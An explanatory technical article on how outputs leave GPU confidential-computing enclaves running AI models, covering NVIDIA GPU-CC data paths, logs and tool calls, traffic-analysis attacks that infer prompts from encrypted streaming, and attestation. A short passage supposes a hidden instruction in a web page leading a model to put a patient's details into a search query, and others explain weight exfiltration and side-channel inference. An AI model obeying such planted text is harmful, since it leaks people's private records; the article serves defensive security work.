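# How AI outputs leave confidential-computing and GPU enclaves, and how that egress can be controlled

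## Trusted execution environments, GPUs and the meaning of egress

Confidential computing uses hardware protections to run a program on someone else's computer while preventing the computer's owner from reading or altering the program's data. Cloud providers offer it to customers whose data is too sensitive to expose to the provider. The chip maker NVIDIA has extended it to graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in large AI models, so a company can now run a model on rented hardware without revealing it to the hardware's owner.

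Egress is everything that leaves such a system, including the answers users want and anything else that leaves in or alongside them. Confidential computing does little to control egress, which is a separate engineering problem. The hardware keeps outsiders from accessing what is inside, but memory encryption does not stop a program inside from sending its own data out.

Suppose a company has trained a language model and runs it on a cloud provider's GPUs, where it answers a hospital's questions about patients. The company doesn't want anyone to copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that amount to the model itself, and the hospital doesn't want anyone to keep its patients' records. Neither trusts the cloud provider, and they don't entirely trust each other. Hardware for this situation is already on the market. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under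 Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud supports confidential machines with NVIDIA's H100 GPU.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data is at rest when it is stored on a disk, in transit when it crosses a network, and in use when it is in memory while a program works on it. Encryption is now routine for the first two, and Microsoft tells customers that Azure already encrypts both. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily has to decrypt data before computing with it. Homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted data directly, but *OTRO* (2026), a paper on confidential language-model serving, dismisses it as too slow for interactive use. So the hospital's question can travel to the cloud provider's machine encrypted and still end up unencrypted in memory, where an administrator with enough privileges can read it.

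Confidential computing is usually defined as the protection of data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. "Attested" means the hardware can supply signed evidence of what was loaded. The definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body.

A trusted execution environment (TEE, or enclave) is a hardware-isolated region whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or change data in use inside the TEE, or change the code running there. These parties may include other applications, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), administrators, the service provider and the owner of the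 hardware. The protection has to be built into the hardware because a breach in any layer can undo the security of the layers above it.

All three properties concern what outsiders can do to the enclave, and none restricts what the code inside may do with the data it reads.

Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX held a single process. The form that matters for AI is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), in which the hardware protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system and applications. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *OTRO* explains that a CVM avoids the size limits of the older enclaves and can use terabytes of memory, which suits large models.

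That convenience enlarges the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, explain that designers typically leave the host out of the TCB because its software has such a large attack surface, and that this doesn't imply that the host is malicious. But for the claim "nobody but the hospital will see these records", a CVM's TCB still includes the processor and its firmware, the guest operating system, and the company's entire inference server with its libraries, since a fault in any of them could expose the records.

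### Why the GPU has to be inside

A CVM alone protects only memory on the CPU side, but a language model runs mostly on the GPU, which also holds its weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists what an operator can read in unprotected host memory and on unprotected connections between chips: the prompt, the generated text, the weights and the KV cache (stored intermediate results for text the model has already processed). With a CVM alone, the hospital's questions would travel to the GPU unencrypted.

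GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) is NVIDIA's mode for closing that gap. The GPU starts in a confidential state. Software in the CVM checks the GPU's attestation, and the CVM and GPU then exchange data over an encrypted link. If a model spans several GPUs, the hardware can also encrypt the traffic between them. This puts the CPU and GPU inside one protected boundary, with the cloud provider outside it.

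Slower performance is no longer a strong reason to avoid this protection. Asad and Grunseid compared identical runs with it on and off, on a server with eight B200 GPUs, and found that it reduced the throughput of well-configured inference by about 1 to 3%. Stock software lost 30 to 40%, which they attribute to avoidable settings. Their results call for some caution because they work for Confidential.ai. They also measured only performance and assumed that the security guarantee holds.

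As of late 2026 NVIDIA counts three generations of GPU with the feature, named Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

- Hopper includes the H100 and H200.
- Blackwell includes the B200, the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes B200 and B300 systems that join up to eight GPUs over encrypted links.
- Rubin arrives in a rack called Vera Rubin NVL72, which puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single protected domain. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do this for a whole rack. It is also very new: Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that manufacturers were building systems for delivery in the autumn.

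NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for its container software pairs Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with AMD processors under SEV-SNP or Intel processors under TDX. NVIDIA also requires all the GPUs in a machine to go to one confidential virtual machine. In the hospital case, the company's inference server would therefore have the machine's GPUs to itself, behind one boundary.

A further option, Confidential Bare Metal, appeared on 21 October 2026. It lets developers of frontier models run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers owned by third parties, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026). The model's owner operates and verifies the environment, and the infrastructure provider stays outside it.

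### The host is the adversary and the workload is trusted

In the threat model behind all this hardware, the adversary is the host, meaning the machine outside the enclave and whoever runs it. The workload, which is the software the customer loads into the enclave, is trusted. A speaker quoted in Superuser, an infrastructure publication, said that "the workload doesn't trust the infrastructure". The adversary can run any software on the host. It handles everything that passes between the CVM and the disks and network cards, and it can feed the CVM malformed input, a false time of day or bad random numbers. It succeeds if it reads or alters what is inside the enclave.

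By general agreement, confidential computing does not stop the host from starving the workload of processor time, cutting its network or switching it off. The documents differ on physical attacks. The Consortium counts basic ones, such as tapping a memory bus, as in scope and excludes long, invasive work on the chip. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among the things its system does not protect against, along with side channels, which are unintended leaks through signals such as timing and power use.

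Three other entries on the same list matter more for egress: a malicious workload image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, and an application that logs the data it handles. Academic descriptions also assume correct code, but with less emphasis. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) says that a trusted computer is meant to guarantee that a "(correctly constructed)" program does what it is told. It describes the TEE as a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals selected data to certain users. That description is fair, provided one remembers that the program inside the box selects the data.

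NVIDIA claims more for confidential computing in its marketing than its threat model supports. NVIDIA's post *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes distrust among three parties. The model owner fears that the infrastructure provider will steal the weights. The infrastructure provider cannot assume that a tenant's workload is benign. The data owner fears that the infrastructure provider will look at the data, and that the model owner will misuse or leak it. The post says that confidential computing solves this, but the technology only protects the weights and data from the infrastructure provider. The data owner must still worry about the model owner's software, although evidence of which software is running may offer some reassurance. The infrastructure provider is arguably worse off, because it can no longer inspect what its tenant is doing.

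Egress control starts from the reverse question of what the workload can send out, and to whom, if it is compromised, badly written, or acting against the wishes of the people whose secrets it holds.

In the hospital case, this could happen in ordinary ways even while the memory encryption works as designed. An attacker could send a crafted request that exploits a bug in the inference server and makes it open a connection to the attacker's machine. A developer at the company could leave debug logging on, which would send every prompt, including patients' names, to the cloud provider's logging system as plain text. The company could keep a copy of each record to train its next model. If the model has access to web search, a document with hidden instructions could get it to put a patient's details into a search query.

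### What can leave

Egress is any flow of information from inside the trusted boundary to outside it. The definition deliberately covers permitted flows as well as leaks, including encrypted traffic and patterns of response times that an outsider can decode. If the compromised server sends the records to the attacker over an encrypted connection, the attacker can read them all even though the cloud provider sees only ciphertext.

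"Outside" includes other customers. If the company serves several hospitals from one machine and one hospital's record appears in another's answer, the record has leaked, even though the host never saw it. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) presents a design that tracks the flow of information on the GPU to keep users' data apart. A variant places the design's monitor inside a CVM.

The sizes below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a single inference server. Text sizes assume about four bytes per token, the word fragment that language models process and generate.

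| What leaves | In the hospital case | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Text returned to a doctor | A few kilobytes |
| Tool call | A database query or web search that the model issues | Up to a few kilobytes, often many per question |
| File | A discharge letter, a spreadsheet, an image | Kilobytes to many megabytes |
| Log entry | Time, user, status, perhaps the full prompt | Hundreds of bytes, or kilobytes with the prompt |
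| Telemetry | Load, speed and error counts | Bytes to kilobytes per reading |
| Crash dump | A copy of memory after a failure | Megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes |
| Prompt | The question with extracts from the record | Kilobytes to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Key | The key that decrypts the model | 32 bytes for a 256-bit key |
| Weights | The whole model | About a terabyte |

The hospital pays only for the answers, files and results of tool calls. Logs, telemetry and crash dumps exist for the engineers who keep the service running, and they are easy to forget because people rarely think of them as output. Prompts, keys and weights should not leave the boundary in readable form, but any of the other outputs can contain them, and a crash dump may contain all three.

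The hardware closes a few of these exits. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's profiling tools turn off tracing of GPU programs in confidential mode, so that protected memory cannot leak through the profiler. For the rest, NVIDIA's reference architecture makes the data owner, here the hospital, responsible for controlling approved inputs, outputs and telemetry collection. Memory encryption does not enforce any of these controls, and NVIDIA's table of roles assigns the network and monitoring to the platform operator, here the cloud provider.

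The number of tool calls is growing. Techzine reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in 2026 that one prompt can launch "a thousand-step journey" of reasoning, retrieval and tool use. Each step that reaches an outside service sends another message across the enclave boundary, and no doctor reads most of these messages.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. A trillion is a round guess, because developers of closed frontier models seldom publish their parameter counts, though Techzine gives it as the upper end of what a desk-side machine with 748 gigabytes of memory can run. Eight B200s, with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, hold nearly 1.5 terabytes, so a complete frontier model of that size can sit behind a single server's exit if it is stored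 at 8 bits or fewer per parameter.

Smuggling a terabyte of weights out through 4-kilobyte answers would require 250 million answers, even if every byte carried stolen data and none of it answered the question. At 10,000 questions a day, one hospital would take 68 years to receive that many. A thousand such hospitals on the same service would receive them in 25 days, so the protection provided by the weights' size depends heavily on traffic.

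These numbers are no reassurance for the patients, because a name and a diagnosis fit into fifty bytes. The key to the model weights is also small, at 32 bytes. In NVIDIA's design, the model provider distributes the weights as encrypted files, and a key-release authority gives the key to an approved workload. Anyone who has kept a copy of those files, which could well include the cloud provider that stores or delivers them, needs only the key to decrypt them.

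## How data travels out of a GPU and its confidential virtual machine

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and most chat services send each token as soon as it is ready. In the hospital case, each token crosses untrusted hardware twice on its way to the doctor, first over the PCIe link between the GPU and the CPU and then over the network. The GPU encrypts the token for the PCIe link, and the inference server encrypts it again for the network. The token is unencrypted inside the CVM between these two steps.

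NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the GPU side works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest by experimenting on an H100. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026.

### From GPU memory to the doctor's screen

One token takes the following route.

1. The GPU computes the token and stores it as a small number in the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot reach. A program running on the GPU cannot write the number anywhere else. Once a compute engine has used protected memory, the hardware blocks its access to everything outside and raises a fault.
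2. A copy engine, the unit that moves data in and out of GPU memory, encrypts the number with a session key that the GPU shares with the CVM.
3. The copy engine writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer. This detour exists because the GPU cannot access the CVM's private memory, so the two sides need a shared area, and the host can read that area too.
4. NVIDIA's driver software in the CVM fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into private memory.
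5. The inference server looks up the piece of text that the number stands for. Any filtering or logging that the company has built into the server can happen here.
6. The server encrypts the text with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, and the CVM puts the result in a second shared buffer for the network card.
7. The host's network card sends the packets, and the doctor's browser decrypts them.

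The evidence for steps 2 to 4 is partly indirect because the token is copied through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. Gu and colleagues call their account of this path "reasoned speculation". Asad and Grunseid later observed one end of the path on a B200. They attached a probe to the decryption function in the CVM while 8.25 gibibytes travelled from GPU to CPU. The probe recorded 17,505 calls that decrypted 8.44 gibibytes in total, or about 517 kilobytes per call, which matches the size of the staging buffer.

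| Where the token is | Who can read it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU protected memory | The GPU's own engines and the programs that the workload runs on them | The workload, or the host by resetting the GPU |
| Staging buffer | The GPU and the CVM, which hold the session key | The host, by deleting, delaying or corrupting the ciphertext |
| CVM private memory | The inference server, the guest operating system and any other privileged software in the CVM | The same software, or the host by halting the CVM |
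| Network buffer and host network card | The two ends of the TLS connection | The host and every network operator on the route |
| Doctor's computer | The doctor and the software on that computer | Nobody, since it has arrived |

The host can interrupt the token at almost every stage, but it never sees the contents. If the host corrupts the ciphertext in the staging buffer, the CVM's integrity check fails. The check also fails if the host substitutes an old message, because each channel's counter advances with every encryption. Resetting the GPU doesn't expose the contents either, since the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the memory becomes visible again. Only software in the CVM can both read the finished answer and hold it back. To block only improper outputs, the host would have to identify them by size, timing and destination.

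The copy engine encrypts all data the same way, whether it is a diagnosis, a block of model weights or a string of zeros. If an attacker takes over the inference server and uses it to request a copy of the weights, the GPU encrypts them for the PCIe link, the CVM decrypts them, and the server can send them to the attacker over TLS.

The encryption would hardly slow this down. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10.7 gigabytes per second from one GPU to the CPU, and found that the way to increase throughput is to use more GPUs. If a terabyte of model weights were spread evenly over eight GPUs and all eight links ran at that speed, the weights could reach the CVM's memory in about 12 seconds, and the network connection would then be the bottleneck.

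Step 6 also depends on where the company ends the TLS connection, which the hardware doesn't enforce. Many web services end it at a load balancer, a machine that receives requests and distributes them among servers. If the company put its load balancer outside the CVM, the cloud provider could read every answer there, even though the encryption between GPU and CPU worked as designed.

### The session keys

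Before the GPU accepts any work, it and NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver in the CVM agree on a shared master secret and derive all the session keys from it. The keys that Gu and colleagues listed for an H100 total 44, and three kinds of engine use them.

| Engine | Keys for data entering the GPU | Keys for data leaving the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs the GPU's control software | 2 | 4 |
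| Secure Processor (SEC2), which handles security tasks such as erasing memory | 6 | 0 |
| Eight logical copy engines | 16 | 16 |

The GSP's four outgoing keys protect its replies to the driver, its memory transfers, and two types of report about memory faults. Each copy engine has two keys for each direction, one for ordinary applications and one for the operating system's kernel. The six SEC2 keys protect only data sent to SEC2, because it can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it.

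A token leaves the GPU encrypted under one of the copy engines' outgoing application keys. Gu and colleagues found that the CUDA driver library, which runs as part of the application, fetches these keys from the kernel-mode driver. They observed the library using the keys by substituting their own version of OpenSSL, its encryption library. The key that protects a token from the host is therefore inside the inference server's own process. This is a sensible way to keep the host out, but the GPU's encryption cannot restrain the inference server, which has to be able to decrypt whatever the GPU sends it.

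### Six paths between CPU and GPU

Generated tokens are a small part of the data that passes between the CVM and the GPU. Gu and colleagues identified six data paths by adding logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls to the closed-source ones, and comparing their observations with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s and AMD processors running SEV-SNP, but at the time it could assign only one confidential GPU to a CVM. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

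| Path | What it carries | What the host can still see or change | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls | The driver's commands to the GSP, and the replies | Message headers and positions in the queue | Encrypt the headers and queue data too |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The driver's reads and writes of protected GPU memory | Rough transfer sizes, through timing | Make every call take the same time, or add noise |
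| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new fault | None, since faults are rare and the risk is low |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that manage memory shared between CPU and GPU | Queue pointers and completion signals in the SEC2 channel | Encrypt these fields |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | The commands themselves, and the signals that report completion | Stronger protection for the channel |
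| CUDA | User data, weights, GPU programs and their settings | Unknown | None possible without knowing more |

The procedure calls leak the most. The GPU and driver encrypt the contents of each message but leave its header readable, and the header includes the number of queue slots the message occupies. When a message takes more than one slot, this number is enough to infer the type of command with high accuracy. The host can also alter the queue positions, which may let it make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but it cannot forge commands without the key.

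The timing leak is cruder, but a host that watches the procedure calls could use it to tell large transfers from small ones. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 memory transfers between the CVM and the GSP over one CVM's lifetime, 453 of them reads and the rest writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time whatever their size, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer.

The scrubbing problem arises because SEC2 cannot encrypt. SEC2 verifies a signature on each command to erase memory, so the host cannot tamper with the command, but the host can alter the unprotected signal that the erasure has finished. The channel that SEC2 uses for unified virtual memory has similar gaps. The host might redirect the GPU to a different list of commands on that channel, though SEC2 should refuse to run any command without a valid signature.

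These leaks let a host learn what sort of work the GPU is doing and when, but none of them exposed a patient's record, a token or a model weight. Gu and colleagues ran drivers from NVIDIA's 550 and 570 series, and Asad and Grunseid used the newer version 595, so NVIDIA may have closed some of the gaps since.

The gap in the evidence about CUDA is more serious because CUDA carries the tokens and the weights. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA fetch its keys and call the encryption library, but not how it protects each kind of data. They expect it to send large items such as weights through the copy engines, and smaller ones such as a program's launch settings through a security engine like SEC2. They mark both the confidentiality and the integrity of the CUDA path as unknown in their results table.

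Gu and colleagues also tested the barrier between the host and the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures the chip. With confidential mode off, an administrator can freely read and change these registers. The researchers read the entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, once with the mode off and once with it on. With it on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned a value. With it off, 7.94% returned values.

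That is a large reduction, but a register that reads as zero may be either protected or unused. NVIDIA does not document what the 1,042 readable fields contain. Some must stay readable so the host can manage the GPU. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what each field does and why it is needed.

### Traffic between GPUs

A large model is often spread over several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every token. They do this over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switches called NVSwitches. These results are computed from the hospital's prompt, so they need as much protection as the prompt does.

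On Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA left NVLink, which carries data between GPUs, unencrypted for the sake of performance. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, report that the multi-GPU configuration, called Protected PCIe, encrypts only the PCIe traffic between CPU and GPU. Someone who could tap the links or switches inside an eight-H100 server could therefore read or alter what the GPUs send to each other. That would probably take physical access to the server, which the cloud provider has. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink as well, and the measurements by Asad and Grunseid include the resulting overhead.

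For now, data going from GPU memory to the network always passes through the CVM. Without confidential computing, operators can use a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, to move data quickly between servers. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this feature, so data for another server has to go through the CPU first. This slows transfers but helps control egress, because software in the CVM can examine whatever the GPU sends out.

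That may change with TDISP, a new standard that lets a CVM admit a device to its trusted boundary. The device can then read and write the CVM's private memory without a staging buffer. Intel and AMD are building support for TDISP, and Linux gained the first pieces in version 6.19, in February 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's release notes for driver 590 still describe staging buffers as the only mechanism on Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid expect that once both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, direct transfers between them will become possible again inside the trusted boundary. Data could then leave GPU memory without passing through the inference server's memory, so an inspection step there would miss it.

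### What the encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid report a low overall overhead of 1 to 3% for well-configured inference, but the overhead varies widely along the token's route. Encrypting a single token adds little time, since setting up the cipher for a small transfer takes 3 to 6 microseconds, compared with 5 milliseconds or more to generate a token in their tests.

Serving software normally starts computing the next token while the last one is still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode, the copy forces the software to wait, leaving the GPU idle. On an unmodified version of SGLang, a widely used serving program, this cut the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by 34 to 39%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread. In a test of this change with a 72-billion-parameter model, the median loss was 1.2% over ten combinations of input and output length.

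Each command to the GPU also took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because it travelled over an encrypted channel. An unoptimised program may send 180 commands per token, and in a synthetic test this made each step take 2.4 times as long. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single unit reduced the slowdown to 4%.

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software cannot remove. Direct copies between B200s lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth, and the delay for small writes rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For the collective operations that large models rely on, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10%, although the speeds they list (156 against 185 gigabytes per second in one test) imply closer to 16%.

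The slowdown depends on the workload. A 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs lost about 14% of its throughput when it produced 256-token answers, and about 3% at 2,048 tokens. Running the same model on four GPUs halved the loss at 2,048 tokens to 1.5%, because less traffic crossed NVLink. Training on eight GPUs was 11 to 13% slower in two of the three configurations tested, and 24% slower in the third, which used 8-bit arithmetic. The hospital's short clinical questions would fall towards the higher end of the range for inference, though even a 14% loss is modest.

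### Exits that software opens

The link to the GPU encrypts its traffic automatically, but software in the CVM has to encrypt data sent to disks and ordinary network cards. According to Gu and colleagues, the software usually uses TLS for the network and disk encryption such as Linux's LUKS for storage, and it encrypts the data in private memory before copying it to a shared buffer. If a programmer forgets to encrypt the data, the plain text ends up in memory that the host can read. Encryption hides the data only from parties without the key, so the recipient can always read it.

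**Logs** can expose data to different parties depending on where they are sent. If an error message quotes a prompt and goes to the CVM's virtual console, which the host supplies, the cloud provider can read it. If the message instead goes over TLS to a monitoring company, the reader is that company, which the hospital may never have heard of.

**Telemetry** can reveal information about users' inputs even when it consists only of numbers. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier research in which the length of a model's output revealed properties of the input, such as which language a user was translating into. The researchers had to estimate the length from the response time, but a monitoring system that records the token count of every request would store the exact length. Averages over many requests reveal much less and are usually enough to keep a service running.

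**Debugging** is restricted on the GPU. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the profiling tools and also the fine-grained event timers, which could otherwise serve as a side channel. Ordinary tools still work on the CPU side. Asad and Grunseid attached a probe to the decryption function, where tokens become readable. Their probe only counted calls and bytes, but an engineer with administrator rights inside the CVM could read the tokens at that point. Remote access for debugging is therefore a major way for data to leave.

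**Storage** security depends mostly on who holds the disk key. As with the encrypted weights, the host can keep old copies and read them if the key later leaks. The host can also see which parts of the disk change and when. Temporary files and swap space, where the operating system puts data that doesn't fit in memory, need the same encryption as the company's data files.

**Tool calls** send text to outsiders by design. When the model searches the web for a drug interaction, TLS protects the query in transit, but the search company reads it on arrival. The cloud provider can usually see which server the CVM contacted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which surveys ways to spot AI agents on a network, notes that TLS connections carry recognisable traces of the software library that opened them, so the provider may also be able to tell which program made the call.

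A firewall outside the CVM can close some of these exits completely, for example by blocking every destination except the hospital's. But it cannot distinguish harmless messages from harmful ones on a connection it allows, because TLS hides the contents from the firewall too.

### What encrypted streaming reveals

An observer who cannot decrypt TLS traffic can still work out the length of each message, because the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a small constant. If a service sends every token separately, the packet sizes reveal the length of each token. For example, if each word in "the patient has pneumonia" is one token that includes any space before it, an observer would see lengths of 3, 8, 4 and 10 characters, in that order, and the pauses between them.

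Most research on this leak assumes the observer is an internet provider, a government, or someone on the same wireless network. In confidential computing, the host is even better placed to observe it, because every packet passes through the host's network card and the host can record the timing before the internet adds any noise. Memory encryption does not affect the leak.

In the first well-known attack, in 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from sequences of token lengths. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that they reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

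McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried the easier task of detecting a single sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to a model 100 times. For comparison, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They recorded the encrypted responses of 28 commercial models and trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. They held back a fifth of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise wordings they had not seen.

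McDonald and Bar Or's measure of success combines the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic (precision) with the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags (recall). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. They say the classifier scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models, but their table shows 17 above 97% and 13 at 98% or more. Amazon's and Google's models best resisted the attack, with the classifier scoring between 71% and 84% on them.

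For mass surveillance, McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer could find 5 to 20% of those conversations on 17 of the models with no false alarms. They projected this from a data set in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering, and the estimate is fragile. An observer who finds 20% of the targets gets 0.2 correct hits for every 10,000 background conversations, so one false alarm per 10,000 would make five out of six alerts wrong. The test's 11,716 background questions are too few to rule out an error rate that low. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. However, the attack could be stronger than they measured, because it kept improving with more data and they did not try combining several conversations from one user.

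They also tested three countermeasures. The figures below are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was very vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
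| Packet injection | Adds fake packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or don't know why batching worked much less well on GPT-4o mini than on most of the other models they tried. Batching isn't reliable in general, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent nearly 18 tokens at a time and still leaked enough to appear among the vulnerable models at the lowest recall level. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them, and the network company Cloudflare had done so after the earlier attack. McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

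Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) are far less optimistic in *NetEcho*. They judged that only one of seven common ways of deploying a language model had full defences. They then used a language model to make and refine guesses as they tried to recover whole conversations from the encrypted traffic of medical and legal applications. They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. For the medical data, they report 80% for users' prompts and 65% for the responses.

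Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the reconstruction has at least 50% semantic similarity to the original, so a "recovered" conversation may get the condition right but the details wrong. They also assume that the attacker can use the same application and record many examples of its traffic in advance. The hospital case fits that assumption rather well, since anyone on the staff could collect the examples. A service that only answers clinical questions also gives an observer far fewer possibilities to consider than a general chatbot.

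Agents also leak information through the pattern of their work. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and several thousand runs in which two to five agents worked together on a task. Using only the size and timing of the traffic, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. From the response traffic, it identified which of six types of prompt the user had sent 67% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. It identified which of ten types of task a team was working on about 86% of the time, and 66 to 78% of the time when it saw only one agent's traffic. The paper's abstract gives higher figures of 76.7% for prompt type and 90.7% for a team's task type.

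The conditions favoured the attacker. Pouryousef and colleagues ran small models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a list of known answers. A real observer would face more models, more kinds of task and a noisier network. However, doubling the list of models from ten to twenty only reduced accuracy to 92%.

Their most useful result for a defender is that hiding one feature of the traffic achieves little. When they removed either all the packet-size measurements or all the timing measurements from the classifier's data, it still identified the model about 96% of the time. The remaining measurements, especially those describing bursts of packets in one direction, contained much the same information. For the agent teams, they removed every size measurement, which is roughly what perfect padding would do. The classifier still identified the task 54 to 59% of the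 time from the pattern of calls and pauses, compared with 10% by chance.

A related leak can occur between customers of the same service. Inference servers save time by reusing stored work when two prompts begin with the same text, so a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent a similar prompt. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a defence that shifts the timing of responses and limits the longer delays to traffic that looks like an attack, so that ordinary users don't have to wait. It rejects delaying the first token of a fast response in streaming services because the model keeps generating while that token waits. The later tokens would presumably then arrive in a telltale bunch.

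Sending packets of one fixed size at fixed intervals would hide much more than any of these measures, but it would waste bandwidth and slow down answers. The company has to apply any such method inside the trusted boundary, because a host that added the padding could distinguish it from the data. The company could also send each answer whole instead of streaming it, which removes the token-by-token pattern but leaves the total length visible. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the total volume of the response was enough to identify the type of prompt 37% of the time.

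## What attestation proves, and why it does not govern what leaves

The hospital cannot look inside the company's CVM, so it cannot directly check whether the company pads its traffic, filters its answers or keeps prompts out of its logs. Attestation gives it indirect evidence. The hardware signs a list of the firmware, configuration and software it loaded, and the hospital can compare the list with what the company promised to run. Confidential computing would be of little use without this evidence, but the list only describes what was loaded into the machine and does not show what leaves it.

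### Who checks whom

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334), which defines three main roles.

- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. Here it is the CVM with its GPUs.
- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the approved values for each component, and issues a result.
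- The relying party uses the result to make a decision.

The hospital case has two relying parties. The company decides whether to release the key to its model weights, and the hospital decides whether to send a patient's record. Birkholz and colleagues describe similar decisions by a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to a device that passes attestation, and a healthcare system that sends records only to a machine known to be in a good state, "for some value of 'good'".

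Both decisions are about what enters the machine. Birkholz and colleagues want attestation to prevent leaks through compromised devices. It can do so because the hospital can withhold the record from a machine that fails attestation. Once a machine has passed and received the record, the hospital has no further decision to make.

### From the device key to the model key

Gu and colleagues traced the attestation of an H100 by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. The steps below follow their account up to the verdict, and the last step comes from NVIDIA's reference architecture.

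1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Each time the GPU starts, unchangeable code in the chip loads the firmware and checks it. The GPU then combines its secret with measurements (cryptographic hashes) of the firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. Different firmware would produce a different key.
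3. Verification software in the CVM sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU includes the number in its report. This stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier collects five certificates that link the attestation key to the device key, and the device key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies two of them and the driver supplies three. The verifier replaces NVIDIA's root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an NVIDIA service whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.
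5. The GPU sends the signed report. It contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, along with the versions of the driver and firmware.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and compares the hashes.
7. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the verifier reports success and the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.
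8. A key-release authority checks the evidence against the model owner's policy. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the authority sends the CVM the key that decrypts the weights.

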